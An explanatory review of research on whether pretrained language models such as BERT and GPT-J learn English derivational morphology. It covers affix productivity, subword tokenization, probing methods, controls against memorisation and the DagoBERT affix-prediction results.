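# Probing pretrained language models for derivational morphology

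## Derivation, subword tokens and what a probe can show

Derivational morphology is the part of grammar that makes new words from existing ones. English speakers build *happiness* from *happy* and *unwearable* from *wear*, usually by adding an affix (a prefix such as *un-* or a suffix such as *-ness*). The word that receives the affix is the base, and the result is a derivative. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether language models, neural networks that learn to predict missing or upcoming words in text, also learn this part of grammar. The models often produce correct derivatives. Researchers disagree about whether these correct answers come from stored words, analogy with similar words, or a general rule. All three would usually produce the same output.

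### Why derivation is hard to predict

Inflection makes forms of the same word (*build*, *builds*, *built*), while derivation makes a new word with its own meaning (*builder*, *buildable*). The distinction is not sharp, and many linguists treat them as ends of a scale. For example, *building* is a verb form in "she is building a shed" and a noun in "a tall building".

Hofmann (2023), in *Computational Investigations of Derivational Morphology*, illustrates the difference between inflection and derivation with an invented verb, *barp*. Most English speakers will agree that its other forms are *barps*, *barped* and *barping*. They will be much less sure whether there is a noun *barper*, whether a barper would be a person (like a writer) or a device (like a computer), and whether the noun from *barpable* should be *barpability* or *barpableness*.

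One difficulty is that derivation has gaps. *Hard* gives the verb *harden*, but *cold* gives no *colden*. Inflection has a few gaps too (many people avoid any past tense of *forego*), but these are exceptions that need explaining. Syntax requires a past tense whenever a sentence needs one, whereas people coin derivatives only when they have a use for them. Affixes also carry several meanings. For example, *-er* marks a person in *driver*, an instrument in *computer*, a quantity in *fiver* and a thing lent in *loaner*. Several affixes can also compete for one meaning. English has both *purity* and *pureness*, and both *exclusivity* and *exclusiveness*, and it is hard to say how the words in each pair differ. The choice even varies with the speaker, as Hofmann cites findings that men use *-ity* more productively than women. A test of derivation that accepts only one answer will therefore sometimes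 mark a good word as an error.

### Productivity, types and tokens

Productivity is how readily speakers use an affix to make new words. They can add *-ness* to almost any adjective, but they rarely form new words with *-th*, as in *warmth*. Measures of productivity depend on what is counted. A pattern's type frequency is the number of different words that show it, and its token frequency is the number of times those words occur in running text. Baayen's *Corpus linguistics in morphology* shows that the two can give opposite results. Of 1,600 simple English verbs, 1,454 form their past tense regularly and 146 irregularly, but the irregular verbs have a summed frequency of 1,793,949, against 732,552 for the regular ones. Judging by token frequency, one would wrongly conclude that vowel changes like *sing*/*sang* are more productive than *-ed*.

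Type counts do better, though they mislead when two affixes do different jobs. The Dutch suffix *-ster* makes nouns for women who do something (*geefster*, a female giver), and the Dutch prefix *ver-* makes verbs. Dutch speakers find it easy to invent words with *-ster* and very hard with *ver-*, yet a 42-million-word corpus contains 985 types with *ver-* and only 370 with *-ster*. Baayen's remedy relies on hapaxes, the words that occur exactly once in a corpus. Write V(1, C, N) for the number of hapaxes with affix C in a corpus of N tokens, and N(C) for the number of all tokens with that affix. The potential productivity of the affix is then

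P = V(1, C, N) / N(C)

This ratio can be read as an estimate of the chance that the next token with the affix will be a word the corpus has not yet contained. The prefix *ver-* has more hapaxes than *-ster* (274 against 161), but its many common verbs increase the denominator, so it scores 0.001, compared with 0.031 for *-ster*. A related measure divides the number of hapaxes with the affix by the number of all hapaxes in the corpus, which gives the affix's share in the growth of the whole vocabulary.

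Hapaxes are an imperfect proxy for new words. In *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018) tried to predict how many very rare words (2 to 11 occurrences) each of 133 affixes would have in a Wikipedia text of 1.24 billion tokens. Counts from words with more than 600 occurrences predicted this poorly, with an adjusted R² of 0.4 or less, while samples made up mostly of rare words, with a median frequency around 0.07 per million, got above 0.8. The measure therefore works at scale, but the usual justification for it, that writers coin such words on the spot, is weaker, because many of the rare words are established technical terms like *interaural* in audiology. This matters for tests of language models too, since a word that is rare in one corpus can still be an old word that appeared elsewhere in a model's training data.

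A newer proposal replaces the counts with a learning test. Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025), in *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, train a simple model to map the letter sequences in words to meanings, and measure productivity by its accuracy on words withheld from training. Across the inflectional classes of Finnish nouns, accuracy was higher for classes with more types and more hapaxes, and lower for classes whose typical word was more frequent. Experiments on language models also withhold words and check whether a learned pattern extends to them.

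### How the models take in words

Most of the early experiments use BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer, which is a network that represents each piece of text using the pieces around it. BERT learns by predicting a randomly selected 15% of the tokens (the units into which it divides text) from the context on both sides, with most of the selected tokens replaced by a mask marker. Its training text came to 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and 800 million from books. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones alone, so a test must put all the evidence before the word, whereas BERT can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence using the words on both sides.

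Tokens are often shorter than words because a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (30,000 in BERT's case) and must build all other words from smaller pieces. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common way to build such a vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes. It counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, recounts, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. To split a new word, BPE breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. WordPiece, the method used for BERT, chooses merges by dividing the frequency of each pair by the frequencies of its two parts, which favours pieces that occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. It splits a new word from left to right, taking the longest matching piece in the vocabulary each time. BERT marks pieces that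 continue a word with ##.

Neither BPE nor WordPiece explicitly uses morphology. A segmentation is morphological when every cut falls between meaningful parts, and these methods produce one only when letter statistics favour it. BERT's tokenizer cuts *unwearable* into un, ##wear, ##able, which is ideal. But it cuts *unallowed* into una, ##llo, ##wed, even though the vocabulary contains both *un* and *allowed*. *DagoBERT* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2020) explains that *allowed* exists only as a word-initial token, so the tokenizer cannot use it after *un*. Of the 20,259 bases the paper takes from BERT's vocabulary, only 795 also have a word-internal form.

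The way the tokenizer cuts a word also bears on whether the model can have stored it. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, work through six verbs in *-ize*:

| Verb | BERT's tokens | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Likely source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| stabilize, realize | one token each | not given | a stored vector for the whole word |
| finalize | final, ##ize | 2,540 | stored in the network's weights |
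| mobilize | mob, ##ili, ##ze | 6,904 | stored in the network's weights |
| tribalize | tribal, ##ize | 0 | computed from the pieces |
| templatize | te, ##mp, ##lat, ##ize | 0 | computed from the pieces |

The tokenizer splits *mobilize* badly, but the word appeared thousands of times in BERT's training data, so BERT could learn what that odd sequence of pieces means. *Templatize* was too rare for that. BERT would have to work out its meaning from te, ##mp and ##lat, none of which means anything, whereas *tribalize* is split into two usable parts. If BERT does badly on *templatize*, the tokenizer may be the cause, and the result may be weak evidence of what BERT has learned about *-ize*.

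One weakness of the argument is that a word absent from Wikipedia may still appear in the books that make up about a quarter of BERT's training text. Hofmann and colleagues themselves expect no sharp boundary between storage and computation.

### What each kind of probe measures

A probe is a test of what a model has learned. The studies of derivation use four kinds, and they support rather different conclusions.

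The most direct kind reads off the probabilities that the pretrained model assigns, with no further training. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing an adjective such as *sensitive* and compared *sensitivity* with *sensitiveness* as continuations. If the tokenizer cuts a derivative d into tokens t₁ to tₙ, its score is

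log P(d | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

and the derivative with the higher score counts as the model's preference. Because results can shift with the wording of the prompt, they averaged over 12 prompts. With BERT the equivalent is to mask the affix and look at the probabilities in the gap. Whatever success this kind of probe finds must come from pretraining, which is its great merit. But the scores also reflect how common each word is and how many tokens it takes to spell, and neither of those is knowledge of derivation.

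One can also train a small classifier on the model's internal representations while the model itself stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the method and its problems. The model turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a classifier g learns to predict some property z, such as a word's part of speech, from that representation. If g does well, the representation contains information about z. How much credit the model deserves is less clear, since classifiers extract a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. The classifier may also simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019: train the same classifier on a control task with random labels, which it can only solve by memorising, and compute

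selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They found that linear classifiers tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, sometimes despite high accuracy. This is a risk for derivation because a classifier trained on enough examples of *wear* with *-able* can learn that pair even if the model's representations don't encode it. Even a selective classifier shows only that the information is present in the representations. Testing whether the model uses it to predict words requires intervening on them.

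Fine-tuning goes further and updates the model's weights on the task, usually with one extra output layer. Devlin and colleagues designed BERT for this use, and fine-tuning generally gives the best scores. Its results are also the hardest to interpret as evidence about pretraining, because the model has learned from both the pretraining text and the task examples. Comparing it with the frozen model on the same items helps. If only the fine-tuned model succeeds, the task examples contributed something essential, though pretraining may still have made them easier to learn from.

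The last kind is prompting, which means asking the model in words. In the 2024 study, Hofmann and colleagues had to prompt GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not give them token probabilities. They asked it which of two derivatives it preferred. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals and tests the model the way people use it. But the answer also depends on how well the model follows the instruction, and a choice between two words doesn't show how close the decision was.

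### Four ways to get "unwearable" right

A model given the sentence "this jacket is ___" and the base *wear* could produce *unwearable* in at least four ways.

The model may have stored *unwearable* from its training text, perhaps even from sentences about jackets, and may be reproducing it as a unit. Psycholinguists have good evidence that people also store many derivatives whole.

The model may have stored only a link between base and affix. It has seen *wear* with *-able* in *wearable*, or with *un-* in a spelling like *un-wearable*, and the association is strong enough to determine its choice. Hofmann and colleagues raise this possibility in the DagoBERT study as a reason to distrust good results on frequent words. The link can also come from the probe's own training data, if the same base appears there with the same affixes. Relying on such a link is memorisation, as is recalling a stored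 word, because the model reproduces a pairing or a form from training.

The other two ways are forms of generalisation, which would work even if *wear* had never occurred with these affixes. In analogy, the model picks the form by similarity to individual stored words, such as *unwashable* and *unbearable*, which resemble the target in sound, meaning or typical context. The answer might change if the similar words were different or had different frequencies. A rule applies to every base that fits its description. The rule "add *-able* to a verb with an object, then *un-*" covers *wear* and *google* equally well, regardless of how common either verb is or which other words it resembles.

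*Unwearable* is therefore a poor item for telling analogy from rule. When a pattern is regular, nearly all similar words follow it, so both accounts predict the same form. Their predictions can differ on variable patterns, such as nouns formed from adjectives in *-ive*, where some similar words take *-ity* and others *-ness*. Studies that compare formal models of rule and analogy concentrate on these patterns. A model could also use both. Linguists have long debated "dual-mechanism" theories, in which speakers handle regular forms by rule and irregular ones by memory and analogy.

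### Controls against memorisation

Researchers have to exclude memorisation before they can argue about analogy and rules, and this is becoming harder. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how language models choose German definite articles, cites evidence that verbatim memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training text. Researchers on derivation rely on four controls, which all address the two kinds of memorisation, but none can distinguish analogy from rules.

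| Control | Stored word | Stored link between base and affix | Analogy | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | made unlikely | partly excluded | still possible | still possible |
| Bases kept apart between training and test | excluded for the probe's training, not for pretraining | excluded for the probe's training, not for pretraining | still possible | still possible |
| Nonce words | excluded | excluded for the base as a whole | still possible | still possible |
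| Search of the training corpus | excluded if the count is zero | excluded only if the search covers related words and spellings | still possible | still possible |

Using rare words is the easiest of these controls. The DagoBERT study used derivatives that occur fewer than 128 times in a huge collection of Reddit posts, sorted into seven frequency bands. The average rate is 0.041 per billion words in the rarest band and about 3.5 per billion in the most common. In a text the size of BERT's training data, those rates would give roughly 0.14 and 12 occurrences per word. The control is therefore strong for the rarest band and much weaker for the most common, although books and Wikipedia presumably contain fewer Reddit coinages than Reddit does. A rare word can also have common parts. For example, *unwearable* may be rare even though *wearable* is common.

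Researchers divide the data by base, so that if any derivative of *wear* is in the training set, none is in the test set. A classifier or fine-tuned model then cannot succeed by learning during the experiment that *wear* goes with *-able*. This split does not control for what the model learned in pretraining, and it is irrelevant to probes that involve no training. A study that trains a classifier on rare words needs to control for both pretraining and the classifier's own training.

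Linguists have long used nonce words, invented so that no speaker or model has met them, in the "wug test", in which speakers supply forms of such words. It is hard to make nonce words look like English without recognisably copying real words. *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that does this with chains of letters. It takes a list of real words of one length and extracts every three-letter sequence together with its position. It picks an opening sequence at random, with common ones more likely, then picks a sequence for each following position that begins with the last two letters of the previous one. *Tensus*, for example, combines *ten* from *tennis*, *ens* from French *pensée*, *nsu* from *consul* and *sus* from French *dessus*. The generator can also use two-letter sequences. If all the input words share an ending, the output has it too. Some of the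 output is unusable, so New and colleagues recommend generating about three times as many items as needed and selecting by hand.

In the 2024 study, Hofmann and colleagues used this tool to invent 50 adjectives for each of four suffixes, including *tegornable*, *friquish* and *cormasive*. No model can have stored a noun derived from *cormasive*, or a link between *cormasive* and *-ity*. But the suffixes are real, and a model may well have learned that *-able* is followed by *-ity*. That link is either a narrow rule or the sum of many analogies, so a correct *tegornability* is evidence that the model generalises, but does not show how.

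The remaining control is to search the training text itself. This is possible for GPT-J because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that each invented adjective and both of its possible nouns had a frequency of zero there. To exclude stored links as well, the search has to allow for hyphens and related words. Outsiders cannot run this check on a model whose training text is secret, such as GPT-4, so they have to rely on newly invented words. They also have to keep inventing new ones, since nonce words listed in a published paper can end up in the training text of later models.

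## Predicting the missing affix in a sentence

The study of derivation in BERT began with the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise that researchers had already tried on an older type of network. In *Context-Aware Prediction of Derivational Word-forms*, Vylomova, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) replaced derivatives in sentences with their bases and trained a network to restore the original words. For the base *succeed*, the right answer is *succession* after "As third in the line of" but *success* after "The play was a great".

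In this design, the sentence indicates the intended meaning. The alternative is to supply the meaning as a label, as Cotterell, Vylomova and colleagues did in *Paradigm Completion for Derivational Morphology* (2017). Their networks beat a non-neural baseline by 16.4%. But a suffix like *-er* has more meanings than a short list of labels can cover, so the later work on BERT kept using sentences.

### A network that spells its answers

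Vylomova and colleagues studied nouns formed from verbs. Their data covered 1,456 verbs and 24 suffixes, with 107,041 example sentences from English Wikipedia. Nearly half of the 3,079 word pairs match a verb with itself, for sentences in which the plain verb is correct. They used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It read the words on both sides of the gap and the letters of the verb, then produced the missing word letter by letter. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the missing word exactly.

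The network got 83% right when every test base had also appeared in training, and 52% when none had. Without the sentence, the scores fell to 58% and 36%. Supplying the missing word's part of speech helped a good deal, and the best version, which included it, reached 90% and 66%.

The network's errors on unfamiliar bases are more informative than its scores. It wrote *stoption* for *stoppage*, and sometimes *trailation* or *trailment* for *trailer*. It cannot have copied these words from its training text. It had learned that *-tion* and *-ment* make nouns from verbs, but it had no information about which nouns English speakers form from these verbs.

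Vylomova and colleagues also tried four invented verbs in sentences that had originally contained *transcribe*, *transcription* or *transcript*. Wherever the sentence needed a noun, *laptify* became *laptification* and *crimmle* became *crimmler*, even in place of *transcription*, where a noun for a person or device made no sense. Only the form of *fape* varied much with the sentence. *Fapery* appeared mainly in place of *transcript*, and *fapication* more in place of *transcription*. For *laptify* and *crimmle*, the ending of the verb seems to have mattered more than the context. The demonstration was small, and a rule and an analogy would both give *laptification*, since English verbs in *-ify* regularly form nouns in *-ification*.

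### From Wikipedia nouns to Reddit coinages

In 2020, Hofmann and colleagues applied the cloze test to BERT in the DagoBERT study, the first study of derivation in a pretrained transformer. They took their words from Reddit instead of Wikipedia because people on social media use many derivatives that are not yet part of the standard language.

They started from a published list of productive English affixes. BERT's vocabulary contains 48 of the list's 52 prefixes and 44 of its 49 suffixes as tokens. A program then searched all public Reddit posts for words that combine one of the 20,259 bases with one or more of these affixes. It allowed for spelling changes, so that removing *-ity* from *applicability* gives *applicable*, not *applicabil*. It found 413,271 distinct derivatives in 123,809,485 sentences. In a manual check of 100 derivatives per affix, the program had analysed 99% of the prefixed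 words and 93% of the suffixed words correctly.

The dataset has since had other uses. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022), for instance, used 268,513 words from the dataset to measure how well tokenizers find the boundaries between a word's meaningful parts.

The experiments use only the rarer derivatives, grouped into seven frequency bins. The first bin holds hapaxes, which occur once, the second holds words that occur two or three times, the third four to seven times, and so on up to 64 to 127 times. The hapaxes include *antijonny*, *takeoverness* and *unaggregateable*, while the top bin includes *antimafia*, *lightweightness* and *unwashable*. Words with a prefix, words with a suffix and words with both form separate test sets.

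The researchers split the data in each bin into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They did this in two ways, once keeping the bases in the training and test sets separate and once allowing them to overlap. Most of the study's evidence about memorisation comes from comparing results on the two splits.

For each test item, BERT receives the sentence with the base visible and the affix masked. If b is the base, a an affix and ψ(b, a) the word they form, the task is to find

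â = argmaxₐ P(ψ(b, a) | words to the left, words to the right)

For "this jacket is ___" with the base *wear*, the answer is the pair *un-* and *-able*. BERT chooses only among affixes, and the input shows whether the gap is before the base, after it or on both sides. The test therefore measures which affix BERT chooses where a derivative is known to belong, not whether BERT would have used a derivative there.

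### Scoring by rank

Accuracy would treat a near miss and a wild guess alike, so the study uses mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives partial credit when the right affix is high on the model's list. For an affix a with a set Dₐ of test items,

MRRₐ = (1 / |Dₐ|) Σ 1/Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the rank the model gives to a for item i. Ranks below tenth earn nothing. Suppose that *anti-* is the right answer in three sentences, and the model ranks it first, fourth and twelfth. The items earn 1, 0.25 and 0, so the score for *anti-* is 1.25 / 3 = 0.417. The final figure is the average over all affixes, and a rare prefix counts for as much as a common one.

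A random ordering of 48 prefixes would average a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 48, or about .061, and the study's random baseline scored about that. Higher values are harder to interpret. A model would score .40 if it ranked the right affix first 40% of the time and outside the top ten otherwise, or if it ranked it first 25% of the time and fifth otherwise. MRR is good for comparing models on the same items, but it is not a percentage of correct answers.

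### Hyphens in place of BERT's own segmentation

Prefixes posed a technical problem, because most bases, like *allowed* in *unallowed*, have no word-internal token that could follow a prefix. Hofmann and colleagues tried four ways round this with pretrained BERT, before any training on the task:

| Input for *unallowed* | MRR, hapaxes | MRR, top bin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| un, hyphen, allowed | .197 | .337 | .272 |
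| un, allowed (as if two words) | .184 | .264 | .226 |
| un, ##all, ##owed | .141 | .270 | .199 |
| un, then an estimated word-internal vector for *allowed* | .159 | .179 | .171 |

For the last method, they took the 795 bases that have both a word-initial and a word-internal token, fitted a linear map from one to the other, and applied it to the remaining bases. The hyphen did best in every bin, and they used it in all further tests with prefixes. Suffixes did not need a hyphen because BERT's suffix tokens are already word-internal and can directly follow a base such as *wear*.

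The hyphen presumably works because the prefix and the base both keep their usual tokens, in a sequence like those in the ordinary hyphenated words BERT was trained on. Without the hyphen, tokenizers often merge prefixes into larger tokens. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) compared the tokenizers of several language models on words with negative affixes. Even the best tokenizer kept the affix as a separate token only about 75% of the time, and most failures merged it with adjacent letters, as in "anticlima, tic". The prefix scores in the DagoBERT study therefore show how BERT performs with an aid that is missing from normal text.

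### How the models compare

The study compares three uses of BERT in its smaller version, which has 110 million parameters. The first is the pretrained model, with its ordinary word predictions restricted to affixes. In the second, BERT stays frozen and only an output layer with about 620,000 parameters learns the task. The third is full fine-tuning, and "DagoBERT" is strictly the name of this version alone. An LSTM modelled on the 2017 one, but choosing an affix instead of spelling a word, provides a comparison with earlier work. These are the scores for prefixes:

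| Model | Shared bases: hapaxes | Shared bases: top bin | Separate bases: hapaxes | Separate bases: top bin | Separate bases: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | .373 | .957 | .375 | .417 | .398 |
| Frozen BERT, trained output layer | .296 | .902 | .303 | .354 | .333 |
| Pretrained BERT | .197 | .337 | .199 | .351 | .273 |
| LSTM | .152 | .907 | .139 | .115 | .131 |
| Chance | .064 | .066 | .068 | .064 | .064 |

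With separate bases, pretrained BERT scores twice as high as the LSTM, even though only the LSTM was trained on the task. This is the study's best evidence that pretraining itself teaches something about prefixes. The LSTM also used pretrained word vectors for the context, but BERT is a much larger network that learned to interpret whole sentences.

Training only the output layer raises the mean from .273 to .333, and fine-tuning raises it to .398. So about half of the improvement is possible without changing BERT's internal representations. Some of that half may have little to do with derivation. For example, the output layer can learn how often each affix occurs in the Reddit data, and so correct biases from BERT's pretraining on encyclopedia articles and books.

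Suffixes are somewhat easier to predict. With separate bases, the means are .421 for fine-tuned BERT, .372 for the frozen model, .289 for the pretrained model and .162 for the LSTM. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because suffixes often determine the part of speech, which the surrounding words help predict. In "this jacket is ___", the gap needs an adjective, which rules out *-ness* and *-ize*.

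Words with both a prefix and a suffix are much harder, partly because there are so many combinations (chance is .005). Fine-tuned BERT scores .225 here and pretrained BERT .170, slightly above the frozen model's .164. BERT is also at a disadvantage because it predicts the two masked affixes independently, so it cannot take into account that *un-* and *-able* often go together. The LSTM chooses the pair as a unit.

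Hofmann and colleagues also ran their models on the 2017 data, where fine-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 94.3% with shared bases and 61.5% with separate ones, compared with 83% and 52% for the original LSTM. The difference in their tasks seems to have mattered little. BERT only had to name the suffix, while the original LSTM had to spell the whole word, but the newer LSTM also only named the suffix and did no better than the old one (82.4% and 51.1%). The part of speech mattered more, since the best LSTM of 2017, which was given it, scored 66% with separate bases, ahead of fine-tuned BERT without it.

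### What the models memorise

When the same bases appear in training and test, fine-tuned BERT's score rises from .373 on hapaxes to .957 in the top frequency bin, but with separate bases it stays near .4 throughout. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' ability to connect shared bases with certain groups of affixes, which this report calls memorisation of links.

The numbers suggest that seeing a base in training with a different prefix does not help BERT at test time, though this is an inference and not a result of the paper. A hapax occurs in a single sentence, so the same derivative cannot be in both the training and the test set, even when its base can. There are 60,236 prefixed hapaxes and at most 20,259 bases, or about three hapaxes per base, so many test bases in the shared split must also have appeared in training with a different prefix. Fine-tuned BERT nevertheless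 scores .373 with shared bases and .375 with separate ones. The corresponding figures for suffixes are .427 and .424.

In the top bin, each prefixed derivative occurs in about 87 sentences. If the researchers assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, about 52 would be training examples. *Antimafia* would then appear dozens of times in training, so the model would only have to memorise that *mafia* goes with *anti-*, rather than learn more broadly which kinds of affix suit the base.

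The other models fit this account. In the top bin, the LSTM scores .907 with shared bases and .115 with separate ones, so nearly all of its apparent skill is memory. Frozen BERT scores .902 and .354. Its internal representations are identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the output layer, which learned the pairings during the experiment. A researcher who saw only the .902 could easily have concluded that BERT's representations encode the choice of prefix almost perfectly. Control tasks for probing classifiers are meant to expose this kind of error, and separating the bases exposes it just as well here.

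Research on inflection had the same problem. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, retested three leading systems and a simple LSTM of their own on 90 languages. Average accuracy was 88% when different forms of the same word could appear in both the training and test sets, and 58% when they could not. In German, for example, the plural of *Kind* ("child") is *Kinder*, and the *-er* can't be predicted from the noun. But a system trained on *Kinder* only needs to add a regular *-n* to produce the dative plural *Kindern*. The drop also differed greatly between systems that had scored similarly. The best one fell from 90% to 76%, and the simple LSTM from 85% to 39%.

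*Morphological Inflection* (2023), a critique of how researchers build such tests, recommends reporting results separately for each kind of overlap between training and test items. The DagoBERT study does this for bases. For derivation, it would also be useful to separate test words that appeared in training from those whose base appeared there only with another affix.

Separating the bases cannot affect the pretrained model, which scores almost the same in both conditions. Its scores rise with the derivatives' frequency on Reddit, from .199 to .351 for prefixes with separate bases. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the more frequent derivatives were also more frequent in BERT's pretraining text. If so, memorised words or links probably account for part of the model's success in the higher-frequency bins. That would make the scores on hapaxes the safest estimate of generalisation.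 These are about three times chance for the pretrained model (.199 for prefixes and .221 for suffixes), and between five and six times chance after fine-tuning.

### Which affixes the models confuse

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned BERT's errors on the hapaxes were scattered, as they would be if BERT had learned nothing about derivation. They counted how often it predicted each affix in place of each other affix. They then drew a link from one affix to another when BERT predicted the second in place of the first more than 8% of the time, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters.

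Suffixes cluster largely by the part of speech of the derivative. One cluster contains the verb suffixes *-ate*, *-ify* and *-ize*, and another contains suffixes that form abstract nouns, such as *-ness*, *-ity*, *-ism* and *-hood*. Prefixes cluster by meaning, with *hyper-*, *mega-*, *super-* and *ultra-* in one cluster and *mis-*, *mal-*, *over-* and *under-* in another. When fine-tuned BERT predicts the wrong affix, it tends to choose one with a similar function, such as *-ness* for *-ity* or *-ify* for *-ize*, and the affix it chooses is often more productive than the correct one.

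The model frequently confuses prefixes that have opposite meanings, mixing up *pro-* with *anti-*, *pre-* with *post-*, and *over-* with *under-*. The prefixes in each pair share a scale and a part of speech, and people write about being pro-something and anti-something in much the same sentences. A network that learns from surrounding words therefore has little to distinguish them unless the sentence makes the writer's attitude clear. Hofmann and colleagues connect the finding with other work in which BERT handled negation badly. This confusion limits what the scores can show, because recognizing that *anti-* and *pro-* fit the same gap is only part of knowing what they mean.

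Pretrained BERT makes similar errors, but it also overuses a few affixes, especially *re-*, *non-*, *-y*, *-ly* and *-er*, which are all highly productive in English. To test the connection, the researchers counted the hapaxes that each affix forms in the whole dataset and used this count to predict the affix's MRR on hapaxes. For pretrained BERT, the count accounted for 57% of the variation between prefixes (R² = .566) and 41% between suffixes (R² = .410). After fine-tuning, it accounted for only 42% (R² = .423) and 17% (R² = .169).

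One interpretation is that BERT has learned how productive each affix is, much as speakers do. A simpler one is that it guesses common affixes too often. A model that put *re-* at the top of every list would get a perfect score for *re-*, because MRRₐ covers only the items where a is the right answer. Its wrong guesses would lower the scores of other prefixes, strengthening the correlation further. Pretrained BERT does overuse *re-* and *non-*, and the correlation is weaker after fine-tuning reduces that overuse, which suggests that guessing plays some part. Checking how often BERT is right when it predicts *re-* would help to distinguish the two interpretations.

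Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, give good evidence that frequency can lead BERT to choose the wrong grammatical form. They tested whether BERT makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, using grammatical but meaningless sentences. The error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as frequent. They then retrained BERT on texts with altered verb-form frequencies and confirmed that frequency was a cause of the errors. Predicting a missing affix also means choosing between alternatives for the same gap, so a similar bias towards common affixes would not be surprising.

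### Weak points of the design

Hofmann and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is the affix that the writer used. They give five example answers for the jacket sentence. *Wearity* is not a possible word, *wearer* is the wrong part of speech, and *intrawearable* makes little sense. *Superwearable* would be a good answer, but it counts as wrong because the original had *unwearable*. The scores therefore understate BERT's ability to choose a suitable affix, and the study does not estimate by how much. MRR reduces this effect, since the writer's affix still scores half a point if BERT ranks it second.

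The strict criterion can be arbitrary when suffixes compete. *GLeMM* (2026), which presents a multilingual dataset of derivatives, still treats as an open question why speakers form *scarcity* from *scarce* but *loneliness* from *lonely*, when both nouns have the same relation to their base. If a new word was written only once, by one Reddit user, another user might well have picked the other suffix. Giving people the same sentences would help, because without human scores we can't tell whether .4 is poor or close to the best that anyone could do.

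A smaller problem is that the study leaves out the spelling changes that occur when a base and an affix combine. BERT never has to decide between *ungooglable* and *ungoogleable*, so its results cover only the choice of affix. The reason given is sensible: Reddit users write both forms, as they do with *celebrityness* and *celebritiness*. But spelling is part of making a word, and the 2017 LSTM had trouble with it, producing *wraper* for *wrapper* and *studint* for *student*.

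The most serious weakness is that the study uses rarity on Reddit as a proxy for absence from BERT's training text. Even an exact count for each derivative might mislead for prefixes, because of how they are hyphenated. The study's examples are all written without a hyphen, such as *antimafia*, but BERT receives *anti*, a hyphen and *mafia*, the same input it would get from the ordinary spelling *anti-mafia*. Edited books and encyclopedia articles probably use the hyphenated spelling much more often than the unhyphenated one. If the bins count only unhyphenated forms, they underestimate how often some of these prefixed words appeared in BERT's training text. This is also an inference, and it cannot explain everything, because suffixes involve no hyphen and pretrained BERT does slightly better on them.

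A stricter test would use a model whose training text the researchers can search. Wei and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, and their method would also work for derivation. The books in BERT's training data are not publicly available, so they trained their own BERT on Wikipedia alone and checked which subject-verb pairs had occurred together in a sentence. On natural sentences, the error rate was 3.3% for pairs that had occurred together and 8.8% for pairs that had not. A system that only remembered pairs would have been wrong half the time on the second group. Their BERT had therefore learned something more general about agreement, though having seen the pair still helped.

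## Classifying complex words from their representations

In affix prediction, BERT receives a base and predicts the missing prefix or suffix. Other studies give the model a complete derivative and train a classifier to predict something about it, such as whether the word fits its sentence or expresses approval. Researchers can then segment the same word in two ways and compare the resulting accuracy.

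### Whether a prefixed word fits its sentence

The DagoBERT study contains the first test of this kind. Hofmann and colleagues took the prefixed Reddit words from their affix-prediction experiment, again keeping the bases in the training and test sets separate. For every real derivative, they made a false one by attaching a different, randomly chosen prefix to the same base, leaving the sentence unchanged. With "this jacket is ___", for instance, the classifier might receive *unwearable* as a real item and *interwearable* as a false one. Half the items are real, so guessing gives an accuracy of .5.

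BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. To get one vector for the whole word, the researchers took the highest value in each position across the word's tokens. They passed this vector to a simple classifier, a single layer with 769 parameters (one weight per number, plus a constant). They tested BERT both frozen and fine-tuned, each time comparing the morphological segmentation, which has a hyphen after the prefix, with BERT's own WordPiece segmentation.

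| Segmentation | Frozen: hapaxes | Frozen: top bin | Frozen: mean | Fine-tuned: hapaxes | Fine-tuned: top bin | Fine-tuned: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | .634 | .698 | .669 | .762 | .799 | .793 |
| WordPiece | .572 | .608 | .591 | .739 | .753 | .758 |

When BERT is frozen, the morphological segmentation nearly doubles the margin over guessing, from 9 points to 17. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that BERT has some knowledge of derivation, which bad segmentation blurs by forcing unrelated words to have similar representations. Fine-tuning reduces the gap between the segmentations from .078 to .035, so BERT can evidently learn to handle badly segmented words when it has task examples.

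As in affix prediction, some of the "false" words, such as *superwearable*, are probably fine, so even a perfect judge would score below 1.

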